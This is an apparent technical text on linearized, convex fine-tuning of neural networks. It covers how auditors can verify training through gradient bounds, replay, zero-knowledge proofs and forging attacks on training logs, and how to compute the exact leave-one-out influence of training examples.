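The learning rate $\eta$ has to stay below $2/h_{\max}$, where $h_{\max}$ is the largest curvature, or the error in the steepest direction grows. A rate small enough for that direction may be far too small for the shallow ones. If $\eta = 1/h_{\max}$, each step removes only $1/\kappa$ of the error in the shallowest direction, where the condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. In the linearized two-weight network with $\lambda = 0.5$, the curvature is 5 across the valley and 1 along it, so $\kappa = 5$ and each step removes a fifth of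 the error along the valley.

Achille and colleagues measured a condition number of 1,482.4 at the start of training a non-linear network and 179.7 at the end. At $\eta = 1/h_{\max}$, reducing the error in the shallowest direction a hundredfold takes about 6,800 steps with the initial condition number and 830 with the final one. They suggest that stochastic gradient descent moves an ordinary network into regions where the curvature is more even, making it easier to train as training continues.

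A linearized model trained on squared error can't improve in this way, because its Hessian is the same at every point. The developer could raise $\lambda$ to increase the smallest curvature, but this would change the optimum.

Preconditioning speeds up training without moving the optimum. Instead of subtracting $\eta$ times the gradient, the developer subtracts

$$\eta A \nabla L,$$

where $A$ approximates the inverse of the Hessian. This takes longer steps in shallow directions and shorter ones in steep directions. If $A$ were the exact inverse, a single step with $\eta = 1$ would land on the optimum. As long as $A$ is invertible, $A \nabla L$ is zero only where the gradient itself is zero, so the optimum stays the same.

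The exact inverse of the curvature matrix is too large to compute for a whole network. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature matrix as a product of two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 256 outputs, the full matrix has about 275 billion entries, while the two small ones have about 4.3 million in total. In an ordinary network, K-FAC has to update these matrices as the curvature changes, but Achille and colleagues needed to compute them only once for the linearized model.

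When Achille and colleagues replaced K-FAC with plain stochastic gradient descent, the test error rose substantially on many of their datasets. The objective has the same optimum either way, so the runs without K-FAC probably stopped well short of it. Achille and colleagues agree, and take the higher error as a sign of bad conditioning. For an auditor, convexity therefore guarantees nothing about a particular set of weights unless the developer can show that training converged.

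Replacing K-FAC with Adam gave similar errors on most datasets. On Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of car models, the error was 24.0% with Adam and 27.1% with K-FAC. Two converged runs on the same objective would have matched, but the developers searched over different penalties for the two optimizers, so the gap could come from different objectives or from incomplete convergence.

### Training in instalments

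If the optimum doesn't depend on the starting point, a developer who receives new data can continue training from the current weights and reach the same result as retraining from scratch. In the three-example problem, training on A and B alone gives $7/6$, about 1.167. When C is added, gradient descent from 1.167 approaches the same $11/7$ as gradient descent from zero. The developer has to keep the original linearization and measure the penalty from the original $w_0$. Linearizing again around each round's result would change the tangent features, and the final model would depend on the order the data arrived in.

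Achille and colleagues also trained the linearized model in stages on MIT-67, a dataset of indoor scenes on which the ordinary network did badly. The linearized model's test accuracy stayed close to the reference throughout, and training it took much less computation than retraining a model from scratch each time.

The experiment is limited evidence for reproducibility because the reference was an ordinary network retrained from scratch. The comparison shows that continued training did little damage to accuracy, but not that the linearized model reached the weights it would have reached from $w_0$. Each round stopped under the same training-error rule as the ordinary network, which a model can satisfy well before its gradient reaches zero. A direct test would retrain the linearized model from scratch on the same images and compare the two sets of weights.

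### Randomness that convexity doesn't remove

Random augmentation is one source of variation between runs, because two runs train on different crops of the same images. The developer can generate a fixed set of augmented images in advance and use it as the training data. Another party can then reproduce the objective's optimum from the same files.

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each step, which changes the tangent features from one step to the next. With squared error, the loss averaged over all possible selections is still convex, but its optimum usually differs from the one without dropout, and a run approaches that optimum only through noisy samples. Turning dropout off during linearized training removes the problem.

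The choice of $\lambda$ can also introduce randomness. Developers usually try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out data, so a random split can determine which objective they use. In the three-example problem, choosing $\lambda = 2$ instead of 1 moves the optimum from 1.571 to 1.375. The training set can be random too, as when Achille and colleagues drew training images at random from Caltech-256 and a set of malaria cell images. An auditor needs only the chosen images and settings to reproduce the weights, but reproducing the choice of $\lambda$ also requires the split, the list of values tried and the rule for picking among them.

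### Deterministic training as an alternative

A developer who only wants to repeat a run exactly can keep the ordinary network and make the training program deterministic. Fixing the seed is not enough, because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in single precision, a format with about seven digits. Adding $10^{-6}$ to $10^8$ and then subtracting $10^8$ gives zero, but subtracting $10^8$ from $10^8$ and then adding $10^{-6}$ gives $10^{-6}$.

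A graphics processor (GPU) splits the calculation of a gradient among many parallel units. By default, fast programs often add the results in the order the units finish, which can change from run to run. Qiang and colleagues repeated the same gradient calculation ten times for attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input. The largest deviation in the gradient averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005. Since changing one bit can be enough to make an ordinary network train into a different model, deviations of this size are more than enough.

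Deterministic programs impose a fixed order, so some units must wait for others. In 2021, Summers and Dinneen reported a slowdown of about 15% for cuDNN, a widely used library of GPU routines. For FlashAttention-3, a common implementation of attention, Qiang and colleagues found that determinism reduced the throughput of the gradient calculation by up to 37.9%. They rearranged the work so that the units waited less, which made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast. Attention is only part of the training computation, so the average gain for a complete transformer block was about 5%.

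By September 2026, the slowdown had almost disappeared in one set of tests. *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) rounds each contribution to a whole number on a scale fixed in advance. Adding whole numbers is exact as long as the total fits in memory, so the sum is the same whatever order the units finish in. The deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and its successor took 24% and 19% longer than their ordinary modes. With the new method, a training step for a billion-weight language model took within 0.5% of the time it took with non-deterministic attention. Three runs of 2,000 steps produced bit-for-bit identical weights. The paper is a single-author preprint with tests on one type of GPU, but it suggests that speed will not be a lasting objection to deterministic training.

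Deterministic training can make a run repeatable, so linearizing the network is hard to justify if a developer only has to show repeatability. But deterministic training doesn't make the result any less sensitive to the seed. Other seeds would have produced different models, which may disagree on individual cases. Repeating the run also requires hardware and software that round in the same way. An auditor who tries several years later on a different GPU may get a model that differs as much as one trained with a new seed.

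A converged linearized model is less sensitive to such differences, but rounding can still affect the result. As a rule of thumb, the relative error in the solution can be as large as the condition number times the rounding error of the number format. With a condition number of 1,482, this is about one part in ten thousand in single precision. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in training that keeps only two or three digits, the error could exceed the solution itself. A developer who wants others to obtain the same weights should do at least the final steps in single or double precision, and an auditor should compare weights within a stated tolerance.

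Comparing generated text is less reliable, because rounding also affects a finished model in use. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four language models on prompts that shared the GPU with different sets of other prompts. The weights stayed the same, but the probabilities for the next word or word fragment shifted noticeably when they were between 0.1 and 0.9.

Deterministic training is least helpful when the data change. Removing one example from an ordinary run shifts later examples into different batches, and that alone can make the new run diverge from the old one. The difference between the two models then combines the effect of removing the example with the effect of the new batches, and fixing the seed does not separate them.

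## Verifying the result without repeating the training

An auditor can check the finished weights of a linearized model without knowing how the developer found them. The gradient of the objective is zero at only one point, so the auditor can compute the gradient at the submitted weights and see how close it is to zero. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) calls this gradient the gradient residual and uses it to measure how well a deletion method has worked. It can test a developer's claim about training just as well.

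The auditor needs the pretrained weights (including the starting values of any new output layer), the processed training data, the exact objective and the final weights. Computing the gradient takes one pass through the data, while training usually takes many.

### From a gradient to a distance

Let $\mu$ be a curvature that the objective is guaranteed to have in every direction. Along the straight line from the optimum $w^*$ to the submitted weights $w$, the slope starts at zero and rises by at least $\mu$ per unit of distance. By the time the line reaches $w$, the slope is at least $\mu \|w - w^*\|$. No slope at $w$ can be steeper than the length of the full gradient, so

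$$\mu \|w - w^*\| \le \|\nabla L(w)\|, \qquad \text{and hence} \qquad \|w - w^*\| \le \frac{\|\nabla L(w)\|}{\mu}.$$

With the ridge penalty $\lambda\|\delta\|^2$, the auditor can use $\mu = 2\lambda$ without measuring anything. The argument also works for cross-entropy, because it doesn't rely on squared error.

Suppose a developer submits $w = 1.5$ for the three-example problem. The gradient is $14 \times 1.5 - 22 = -1$, and the penalty with $\lambda = 1$ guarantees a curvature of at least 2, so the optimum must lie within $1/2 = 0.5$ of the submitted weight. The true distance is $11/7 - 1.5$, or about 0.071, but the auditor can compute the bound without knowing the optimum.

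The bound is seven times too large here because the actual curvature is 14, and the penalty supplies only 2 of it. The gap can be much larger in a large network. With $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, the guaranteed curvature is $2 \times 10^{-5}$, so a gradient of length 0.001 proves only that the optimum lies within a distance of 50. The weights may be much closer, since the bound is for the worst case, in which the whole error lies in the flattest direction. The guaranteed curvature also depends on how the developer writes the penalty. Guo and colleagues multiply theirs by $n/2$, where $n$ is the number of examples, which makes the guaranteed curvature $\lambda n$. For 1,000 examples and the same $\lambda$, the guaranteed curvature is 500 times as large.

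A loose bound is no evidence of cheating. To reject a submission, the auditor needs a minimum distance, which comes from the largest curvature $h_{\max}$:

$$\|w - w^*\| \ge \frac{\|\nabla L(w)\|}{h_{\max}}.$$

For example, a developer who declares $\lambda = 1$ but trains with $\lambda = 2$ will submit 1.375. The gradient of the declared objective is then $-2.75$, so the weight is at least $2.75/14$, or 0.196, from the declared optimum. (This formula uses squared error, where the curvature is constant. With cross-entropy, $h_{\max}$ has to be an upper limit on the curvature between the two points.)

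If the upper bound is too loose to be useful, the auditor can take a few more training steps. Suppose they lead from $w$ to $w'$. The distance from $w$ to the optimum can't exceed the distance to $w'$ plus the bound at $w'$:

$$\|w - w^*\| \le \|w - w'\| + \frac{\|\nabla L(w')\|}{\mu}.$$

Gradient descent from 1.5 with a learning rate of 0.05 gives:

| Extra steps | Weight $w'$ | Gradient at $w'$ | Bound on the distance from 1.5 to the optimum |
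|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.55 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.565 | −0.09 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1.5695 | −0.027 | 0.083 |

Each extra step requires another pass through the data. On a large network, the conjugate gradient method, a standard solver for quadratic problems, needs far fewer steps than plain gradient descent. With a condition number of 1,482, it reduces the error a hundredfold in about a hundred steps instead of 6,800. But a hundred passes could take as much computation as the original training. The check takes little computation only if the developer has already done this work by training well past the point where accuracy stops improving.

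The developer also has to keep enough digits. Rounding the exact optimum $11/7$ to BF16 gives 1.5703, which brings the gradient back to $-0.016$ and the bound to 0.008.

### From weights to outputs

An auditor will often care more about what the model does than about its weights. For an input $x$ with tangent features $g(x)$, moving from $w^*$ to $w$ changes the linearized model's output by $g(x) \cdot (w - w^*)$, so

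$$|f_{\text{lin}}(x; w) - f_{\text{lin}}(x; w^*)| \le \|g(x)\| \, \frac{\|\nabla L(w)\|}{\mu}.$$

Example B has a tangent feature of 2, so at $w = 1.5$ its output can be off by at most 1, and the actual error is 0.143. In classification, the auditor can apply the bound to the difference between two labels' outputs, using the difference between their tangent features. If the top label leads every other label by more than the corresponding bound, the exact optimum would give the same answer. The auditor can then list the inputs where the lead is too small to guarantee this.

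With squared error, a much tighter bound holds for the training outputs taken together. The amount by which the objective exceeds its minimum is

$$\|G(w - w^*)\|^2 + \lambda\|w - w^*\|^2 \le \frac{\|\nabla L(w)\|^2}{4\lambda},$$

so the training outputs differ from those at the optimum by at most $\|\nabla L(w)\| / (2\sqrt{\lambda})$ in total length. With $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ and a gradient of length 0.001, this is about 0.16, even though the bound on the weights was 50. The weights can be far from the optimum only in directions that hardly affect the training outputs. A new input may have large tangent features in exactly those directions, so the tighter bound doesn't carry over to it.

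All these bounds apply to the linearized model, not to the original network run with the same weights. An auditor who has approved the weights should therefore also confirm that the deployed software uses the linearized formula, for example by comparing its outputs on some inputs with an independent calculation.

### Replaying an ordinary training run

The gradient check doesn't work for ordinary fine-tuning. The final gradient is often not zero, as Wei and colleagues noted, and even a zero gradient wouldn't single out the submitted weights. In the original two-weight network, for example, every pair of positive weights whose product is 2 has a zero gradient. The auditor therefore needs evidence about the training run.

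Proof of learning, a scheme by Jia and colleagues, uses a training log as evidence. During training, the developer saves intermediate weights, called checkpoints, and records the data and settings for each step. An auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the logged ones. The auditor has to accept small distances because different hardware rounds differently. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) points out that a match shows that a step is plausible but not that it happened.

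*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies selective replay to Qwen2.5-7B, a current language model with about seven billion weights. The trainer used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices added to them. LoRA multiplies the two matrices in each pair, so its objective isn't convex. The trainer first sealed a record of the run, including a digital fingerprint of every batch, and a random draw then selected ten steps to check. The verifier confirmed seven and stopped at the eighth, step 35. By then it had replayed 34 steps, because checking one step can mean repeating the steps before it. The draw had also selected step 51, which the verifier never reached. A separate test showed that the verifier would have rejected that step. The verifier's process used up to about 72 GiB of GPU memory, so an auditor needs hardware much like the trainer's.

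Replaying a sample of training steps takes less computation than computing the full gradient. Each step used 32 text sequences, so the replay covered about 1,100 of the roughly 15,000 in the dataset. But a sample can miss a bad step. If a developer tampered with one step in a thousand, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of picking it. The gradient check covers the whole dataset, and a wrong intermediate step doesn't matter if the final weights are at the optimum.

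Exact replay across different GPUs requires the trainer and the auditor to control rounding. They can calculate at a higher precision than they store, round at agreed points, and have the trainer record which way borderline values were rounded. The auditor can then check for an exact match instead of allowing a tolerance, but must still repeat the computation. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *zkLLMPoT* that replication-based verification, including a 2024 method by Srivastava and colleagues, assumes the auditor can run the training again.

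### Proofs that keep the data secret

Replay and the gradient check both require access to the training data, which a hospital or a competitor may refuse to share. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that access, because it is a cryptographic proof that convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer first publishes commitments to the dataset and the model, which fix their contents without revealing them, and then proves that running a stated algorithm on the committed dataset produced the committed model.

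The proof takes a long time to produce. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that proves a training run step by step. According to Liang and colleagues, Kaizen takes about 15 minutes per step on VGG-11, a small image network by current standards. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) estimate that proving 150 passes of VGG-11 training would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years.

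Two recent systems target LoRA. *VeriLoRA* (2025) is designed to cover the whole calculation, from the model's outputs to the gradients and weight updates. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) claim to prove each training step in 16.8 to 31.2 seconds on text of 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments), with final verification in under 0.2 seconds. At that rate, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. These figures need independent confirmation because they are far below Kaizen's for a much smaller network, and although LoRA trains few weights, the calculation still runs through the whole language model.

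Other systems avoid repeating the training by proving something about the finished model. Tan and colleagues measure how steady the training loss remains under a series of small changes to the weights, which they treat as a sign that the model will do well on new data. Liang and colleagues prove a model's score on test sequences. The developer has to commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the sequences, and so can't tune the model to the test.

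| System | What the proof covers | Model | Reported or estimated proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Every training step | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step |
| Akgül and colleagues | Every LoRA step | Language model | 16.8–31.2 seconds per step (claimed) |
| Tan and colleagues | Steadiness of the loss around the final weights | VGG-11 | 89 minutes in total |
| Liang and colleagues | Score on the auditor's test sequences | Language models with 1.1–1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds, main operations only |
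| Liang and colleagues | Score on the auditor's test sequences | Language model with 13 billion weights | 131 seconds, main operations only |

The proofs in the last three rows take less computation, but they do not show how the developer obtained the weights. A model could pass either test even if the developer trained it on undeclared data.

A convex objective would allow a proof that checks the result and still ties it to the dataset. The developer would prove that the gradient on the committed data is shorter than a stated limit, and the verifier would divide that limit by $\mu$ to bound the distance from the optimum. Tan and colleagues list closeness to an optimum among the properties that others have certified in zero knowledge. The proving time would no longer depend on the number of training steps, but the proof would still have to cover every training example once. If the VGG-11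 estimate is a guide, one of the 150 passes would take about 790 hours, or 33 days, which is still hard to justify for a whole network. A linear head would take much less time, because the proof would not have to cover gradients below the last layer.

### Forging

None of these methods shows that the developer trained on the declared data. Thudi and colleagues demonstrated this problem using the case of a developer who has to prove that a particular record was not used in training. A training step averages the gradients of a batch of examples, and different batches can have nearly the same average. The developer can therefore keep every checkpoint in the log and replace only the batches that contained the record. If the substitutes lead to almost the same updates, the edited log passes replay without any change to the model. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

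They tested forging on a small network trained to read handwritten digits. To forge a step, they drew many random batches that excluded the record and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights were typically about $10^{-6}$ from the logged ones. Even when they drew from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the distance stayed below $10^{-4}$. Larger batches made forging easier because averages over more examples vary less.

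The experiment measured only absolute distances, and with a learning rate of 0.01 the updates themselves may have been small. Thudi and colleagues also forged a sample of separate steps, not a complete log, and they don't claim that the attack defeats every version of proof of learning. They assumed that an auditor must tolerate some rounding error. Deterministic software on matching hardware would let the auditor demand an exact match, which would rule out most substitutes. Sealing the batch fingerprints during training, as in *ReplayAudit*, would also prevent a developer from swapping batches afterwards.

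Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final weights nor the log can prove that a developer has removed a record, so an auditor would have to verify the procedure itself. This conclusion is partly too pessimistic for a linearized model trained to its optimum, because the gradient check uses the entire declared dataset at once and the developer has no batches to choose. Suppose the developer trains on A, B and C, submits $11/7$, and declares only A and B. The gradient on the declared data is then 4.857 instead of zero, because C's contribution is missing. A single undeclared example can escape detection only if its contribution is close to zero, in which case removing it would barely move the optimum.

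The auditor's tolerance determines how small the gradient must be. If the auditor accepts any gradient shorter than 0.001, an undeclared example that contributes 0.0005 can go unnoticed. A test for a single person's record therefore needs a tolerance smaller than that record's contribution. To meet it, the developer may need to train much longer than accuracy alone would justify.

A developer who invents data can still defeat the check, because different datasets can share an optimum. In the three-example problem, change A's target from 1 to 2 and C's from 4 to 3. The objective becomes

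$$(2-w)^2 + (3-2w)^2 + (3-w)^2 + w^2 = 7w^2 - 22w + 22.$$

Only the constant has changed, from 26 to 22. The two datasets give the same gradient at every value of $w$, so even an exact gradient calculation cannot distinguish the false dataset from the real one. The same is true for any two datasets with the same $G^\top G$ and $G^\top r$.

An exact match is harder to construct for a large network because the invented examples must reproduce a gradient with one entry per weight. The developer has less freedom if the examples must be realistic images with ordinary labels. But the developer only has to come within the auditor's tolerance, and averaging helps here as it does in forging a batch, because two large datasets from the same source tend to have similar average gradients. If two customers supplied identical records, the developer doesn't have to invent anything, since no calculation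 on the weights can show whose record was used.

The gradient check can therefore refute a false declaration and show that a declared dataset is consistent with the weights, but it can't prove that the declaration is true. Zero-knowledge proofs of training have the same limitation. Tan and colleagues assume that the committed dataset is authentic and exclude forged datasets from their threat model, and they say earlier work on proofs of training does the same. Evidence of authenticity has to come from outside the model, for example from signatures by the people who supplied the records or from fingerprints that an independent party stored before training began.

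## Calculating the effect of each training example

The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in the weights or outputs when the model is retrained without it. For a linearized model trained to its optimum, this effect is uniquely defined, and with squared error the developer can calculate it exactly without retraining.

### Leaving out one example

Suppose for now that each example has one output. Example $i$ has tangent features $g_i$, residual target $r_i$ and remaining error $e_i = r_i - g_i \cdot \delta^*$ at the optimum. Write $M = G^\top G + \lambda I$, so that $M\delta^* = G^\top r$. Removing the example subtracts $g_i g_i^\top$ from $M$ and $r_i g_i$ from $G^\top r$. If $d$ is the resulting change in the weights, then

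$$(M - g_i g_i^\top)(\delta^* + d) = G^\top r - r_i g_i.$$

Subtracting $M\delta^* = G^\top r$ and rearranging gives

$$M d = -g_i\,(e_i - g_i \cdot d).$$

The bracket is the error that the retrained model would make on the removed example. It still contains the unknown $d$, but multiplying both sides by $g_i^\top M^{-1}$ leaves an equation for the single number $g_i \cdot d$. Solving it shows that the bracket equals $e_i/(1 - h_i)$, and therefore

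$$d = -\frac{M^{-1} g_i\, e_i}{1 - h_i}, \qquad h_i = g_i^\top M^{-1} g_i.$$

The number $h_i$ is the example's leverage, which measures how strongly the example determines its own fit. Raising its target by 1 raises its fitted value by $h_i$. Leverage is always below 1 when $\lambda$ is positive.

Without the denominator, the formula is the influence function, a first-order estimate from robust statistics. It assumes that the optimum keeps moving at its initial rate as the example's weight in the loss falls to zero. This ignores the reduction in the loss's curvature when the example is removed.

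In the three-example problem, $M = 7$. Example C has a tangent feature of 1, a remaining error of $17/7$ and a leverage of $1/7$. The influence function estimates that removing C changes the weight by $-17/49$, from $11/7$ to $60/49$, or about 1.224. Dividing this change by one minus the leverage, $6/7$, gives $-17/42$ and a weight of $7/6$, which is exactly the weight from training on A and B alone. For a test input with a tangent feature of 3, removing C lowers the output by $3 \times 17/42 = 17/14$, or about 1.21.

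| Removed example | Remaining error | Leverage | First-order change | Exact change | New optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.571 | 0.143 | +0.082 | +0.095 | 1.667 |
| B | −0.143 | 0.571 | +0.041 | +0.095 | 1.667 |
| C | 2.429 | 0.143 | −0.347 | −0.405 | 1.167 |

Removing A and removing B have exactly the same effect, but the first-order estimate is twice as large for A. B's remaining error is small partly because B pulls the fit towards itself, so an estimate based on that error understates B's influence.

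The calculation removes the example's term from the loss and keeps the penalty fixed. If the objective averages the loss over the examples, removing one also gives each of the others more weight relative to the penalty. With $\lambda = 1/3$, the averaged version has the same optimum of $11/7$, but removing C moves it to 1.235 instead of 1.167. A claim about an example's effect therefore has to specify the exact objective.

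### Leverage in a large network

In a classical regression with ten weights and ten thousand outputs, the correction hardly matters, because the leverages can't add up to more than the number of weights and so average at most 0.001. Fine-tuning a whole network involves far more weights than outputs. If $\lambda$ is also small, the model may fit nearly every target, and then the leverages are close to 1.

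The influence function can greatly underestimate the effect of removing an example. With a single training example that has tangent feature 1 and target 1, and with $\lambda = 0.01$, the optimal weight is 0.990, and removing the example returns it to zero. Because the remaining error at the optimum is only 0.0099, the influence function estimates a change of 0.0098, which is too small by a factor of 101.

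Achille and colleagues also derive a leave-one-out formula, but a sign error makes the denominator $1 + h_i$ instead of $1 - h_i$. As a result, the correction shrinks the estimate when it should enlarge it. For C, it would give a weight of 1.268, which is further from $7/6$ than the uncorrected 1.224. They add that the correction becomes negligible for large datasets. That is true when leverage is low, but a large dataset doesn't guarantee low leverage if the network has even more weights.

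The kernel form provides all the leverages at once, because

$$1 - h_i = \lambda \left[(GG^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}\right]_{ii}.$$

A developer who has inverted the kernel matrix to find the coefficients can therefore get the leverages from the diagonal of the inverse. Dividing each remaining error by $1 - h_i$ gives the error on that example after training on all the others. The developer can use these errors to choose $\lambda$. In the three-example problem, their squares add up to 8.58 for $\lambda = 1$ and 9.43 for $\lambda = 2$, so the developer would choose 1. This method needs no held-out data, so differences between developers can't come from a random split.

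### Removing several examples

For a group $S$ of examples, let $G_S$ hold their rows of $G$ and $e_S$ their remaining errors. The same steps give

$$d = -M^{-1} G_S^\top (I - H_S)^{-1} e_S, \qquad H_S = G_S M^{-1} G_S^\top.$$

The leverage is now a matrix with one row and one column for each output in the group. In a classification task, it is a matrix even for a single image, because the model produces one output per label.

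The effect of removing a group of examples generally differs from the sum of their individual effects. Removing A alone raises the weight by 0.095 and removing C alone lowers it by 0.405, which sums to a fall of 0.310. Removing both lowers it by 0.371, from $11/7$ to $6/5$.

Duplicates cause much larger gaps. Take two identical examples with tangent feature 1 and target 1, and let $\lambda = 0.1$. Removing one lowers the weight only from 0.952 to 0.909, since the other copy contains the same information. Removing both lowers it to zero, a drop eleven times the sum of the two separate effects. Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simfluence* that a hundred examples that contribute something essential can each have a lower influence score than one example that contributes something minor but unique. The exact single-example formula has the same problem. It correctly gives the effect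 of removing one example, but someone who wants to know where a behaviour came from may need the effect of removing a group.

### Cross-entropy

The exact formula relies on constant curvature. It is one step of Newton's method on the remaining data, starting from the old optimum, and for a quadratic objective that step reaches the new optimum. With cross-entropy, the curvature changes with the parameters, so the step only approximates the new optimum.

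For example, suppose two identical examples each contribute a loss of $\log(1 + e^{-w})$, and the penalty is $0.01w^2$. The optimum is $w = 3.36$, and removing one example moves it to 2.82. One Newton step from 3.36 gives 2.72, which overstates the change by about 18%. A second step gives 2.81. With a penalty of $w^2$, one step has an error of less than 0.001, because the penalty supplies most of the curvature and its curvature is constant.

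### The calculation at scale

For a whole network, the inverse of $M$ is hard to compute, so Achille and colleagues approximate it by reusing the K-FAC matrices from training. They can then estimate the effect of one image on one prediction from the tangent features of both, using a few multiplications with small matrices. Even if the formula is exact for the linearized model, the results are estimates, because K-FAC only approximates the curvature and training may have stopped short of the optimum.

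Achille and colleagues use the estimates to measure how informative an example is. They take the squared change in the model's outputs when the example is left out of training and average it over a validation set. The measure doesn't use the validation labels, so it shows how much an example changes the model but not whether the change is an improvement.

On Oxford Flowers, the most informative images included easily confused flowers, such as English marigolds and Barbeton daisies. The least informative were near-duplicates and flowers with a distinctive shape, such as orchids. Achille and colleagues then removed increasing numbers of images and retrained. Test accuracy fell faster when they removed the most informative images first than when they removed the least informative first.

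This broadly supports the ranking, but the test is lenient. A rough measure could also separate the two ends of the list, and the comparison doesn't include images dropped at random. A direct test would remove one image, retrain to the optimum, and compare the new outputs with the predicted ones. The low scores for near-duplicates also need care, because each copy may be dispensable only while the others remain.

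Sun and Valaee come closer to a direct test. In their kernel-form method, a removed example's coefficient must end at zero, so its change is known in advance and they only have to solve for the coefficients of the remaining examples. Removing 90% of the images also removes 90% of the unknowns, so the method needs less computation as more data is removed.

They tested it on two linearized networks. One was a fully connected network with three hidden layers, trained with cross-entropy on 200 images of each digit from MNIST. The other was a small convolutional network, trained with squared error on 1,000 airplanes and 1,000 automobiles from CIFAR-10. They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the data (only airplanes in the second case) and retrained for comparison. The estimated weights were close to the retrained ones and gave similar accuracy on the removed images.

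The MNIST result is a better test of the approximation than the CIFAR-10 result, because one Newton step had to account for removing up to nine tenths of the data under cross-entropy. Sun and Valaee use the curvature of the remaining data, so their estimate is exact in theory with squared error, and the CIFAR-10 result mainly confirms that the solver works.

They also applied the estimates to their ordinary network for telling handwritten 3s from 8s. The estimates matched retraining more closely when $\lambda$ was larger, because a strong penalty keeps the weights near their starting point, where the network behaves almost like its linearization. Larger values also lowered test accuracy, so a developer who uses the penalty to make an ordinary network predictable loses some accuracy and still gets only an approximation.

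Sun and Valaee linearized all these small networks at their random initial weights. A pretrained network may need a smaller weight change to learn a new task, which would make the approximation better. Sun and Valaee suggest this but did not test it.

### Influence functions in ordinary networks

Koh and Liang brought influence functions into machine learning in 2017, and people have since applied them to ordinary networks of every size, with uneven results. Sun and Valaee report that Basu, Pope and Feizi found in 2021 that a common random-sampling method for estimating the inverse curvature can make influence estimates unreliable in deep networks.

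Influence functions assume a unique optimum, which ordinary training doesn't provide, and a better approximation of the inverse Hessian doesn't solve this problem. An ordinary network's Hessian can also have zero or negative curvature in some directions. In practice, people replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the curvature that comes from the network's non-linearity, and add a small multiple of the identity matrix, called damping. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) worked out what the resulting estimate measures in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* As *Steering by Influence* (2026) summarizes their finding, the damped estimate describes exactly how the trained weights would respond to a small change in one example's importance if one penalty discouraged the weights from moving far and another discouraged the outputs on the training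 data from changing. This response is different from the effect of retraining.

The damped Gauss–Newton matrix is also the curvature matrix of the ridge-penalized loss for a network linearized around its final weights. So people who calculate influence this way already replace the ordinary network with a convex approximation. In convex fine-tuning, the developer trains and deploys the approximation itself, so the calculation describes the model in use.

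Tests on language models have had mixed results. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues scaled the calculation to models with up to 52 billion weights and found their estimates competitive with those of iterative methods that need much more computation. This shows that the calculation works at that size, but not that it predicts the results of retraining. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions performed consistently poorly in most of the tasks tested.

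In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data to see whether examples with high scores were relevant to the outputs. These examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the linguistic pattern or fact in question, and the results varied by setting. High scores may therefore help find examples to inspect, but they are weak evidence that a particular example caused a particular answer.

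An outside auditor may have only the finished model and the training data. For this case, Wei and colleagues propose a different standard, which is to continue training with and without the example, average over several data orders, and compare the outputs. Influence functions approximated the difference in outputs only moderately well. A simple inner product of gradients sometimes did better at first, but it became less accurate as the extra training went on.

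### Differentiating through the training run

Ordinary training has no single optimum, so the strongest alternative is to study one particular run. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the seed, the data order and everything else that could vary. It gives each example a weight in the loss, which is 1 when the example is present and 0 when it is not. These weights then fully determine the final model. The method works backwards from the last training step to the first, uses the chain rule to calculate how each example affected the chosen output at each step, and adds up the contributions. The sum is the exact derivative of the output with respect to each example's weight, and calculating it does not require an inverse curvature matrix.

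To test the predictions, they removed random subsets of the data and retrained with the same seed and order. They then measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, where 1 means that the predictions put the subsets in the right order and 0 is no better than chance. With 1% of the data removed, the correlation was 0.96 for a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion weights fine-tuned with LoRA, it was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. (Those methods aim to predict the average over many runs, so a test based on a single run puts them at some disadvantage.)

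The predictions get worse as more data is removed, clearly so at 20%. The method also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not make the derivative jump. Developers may have to adjust the training procedure to achieve this. Each test input needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to reduce this compute by recovering the scores for many test inputs at once.

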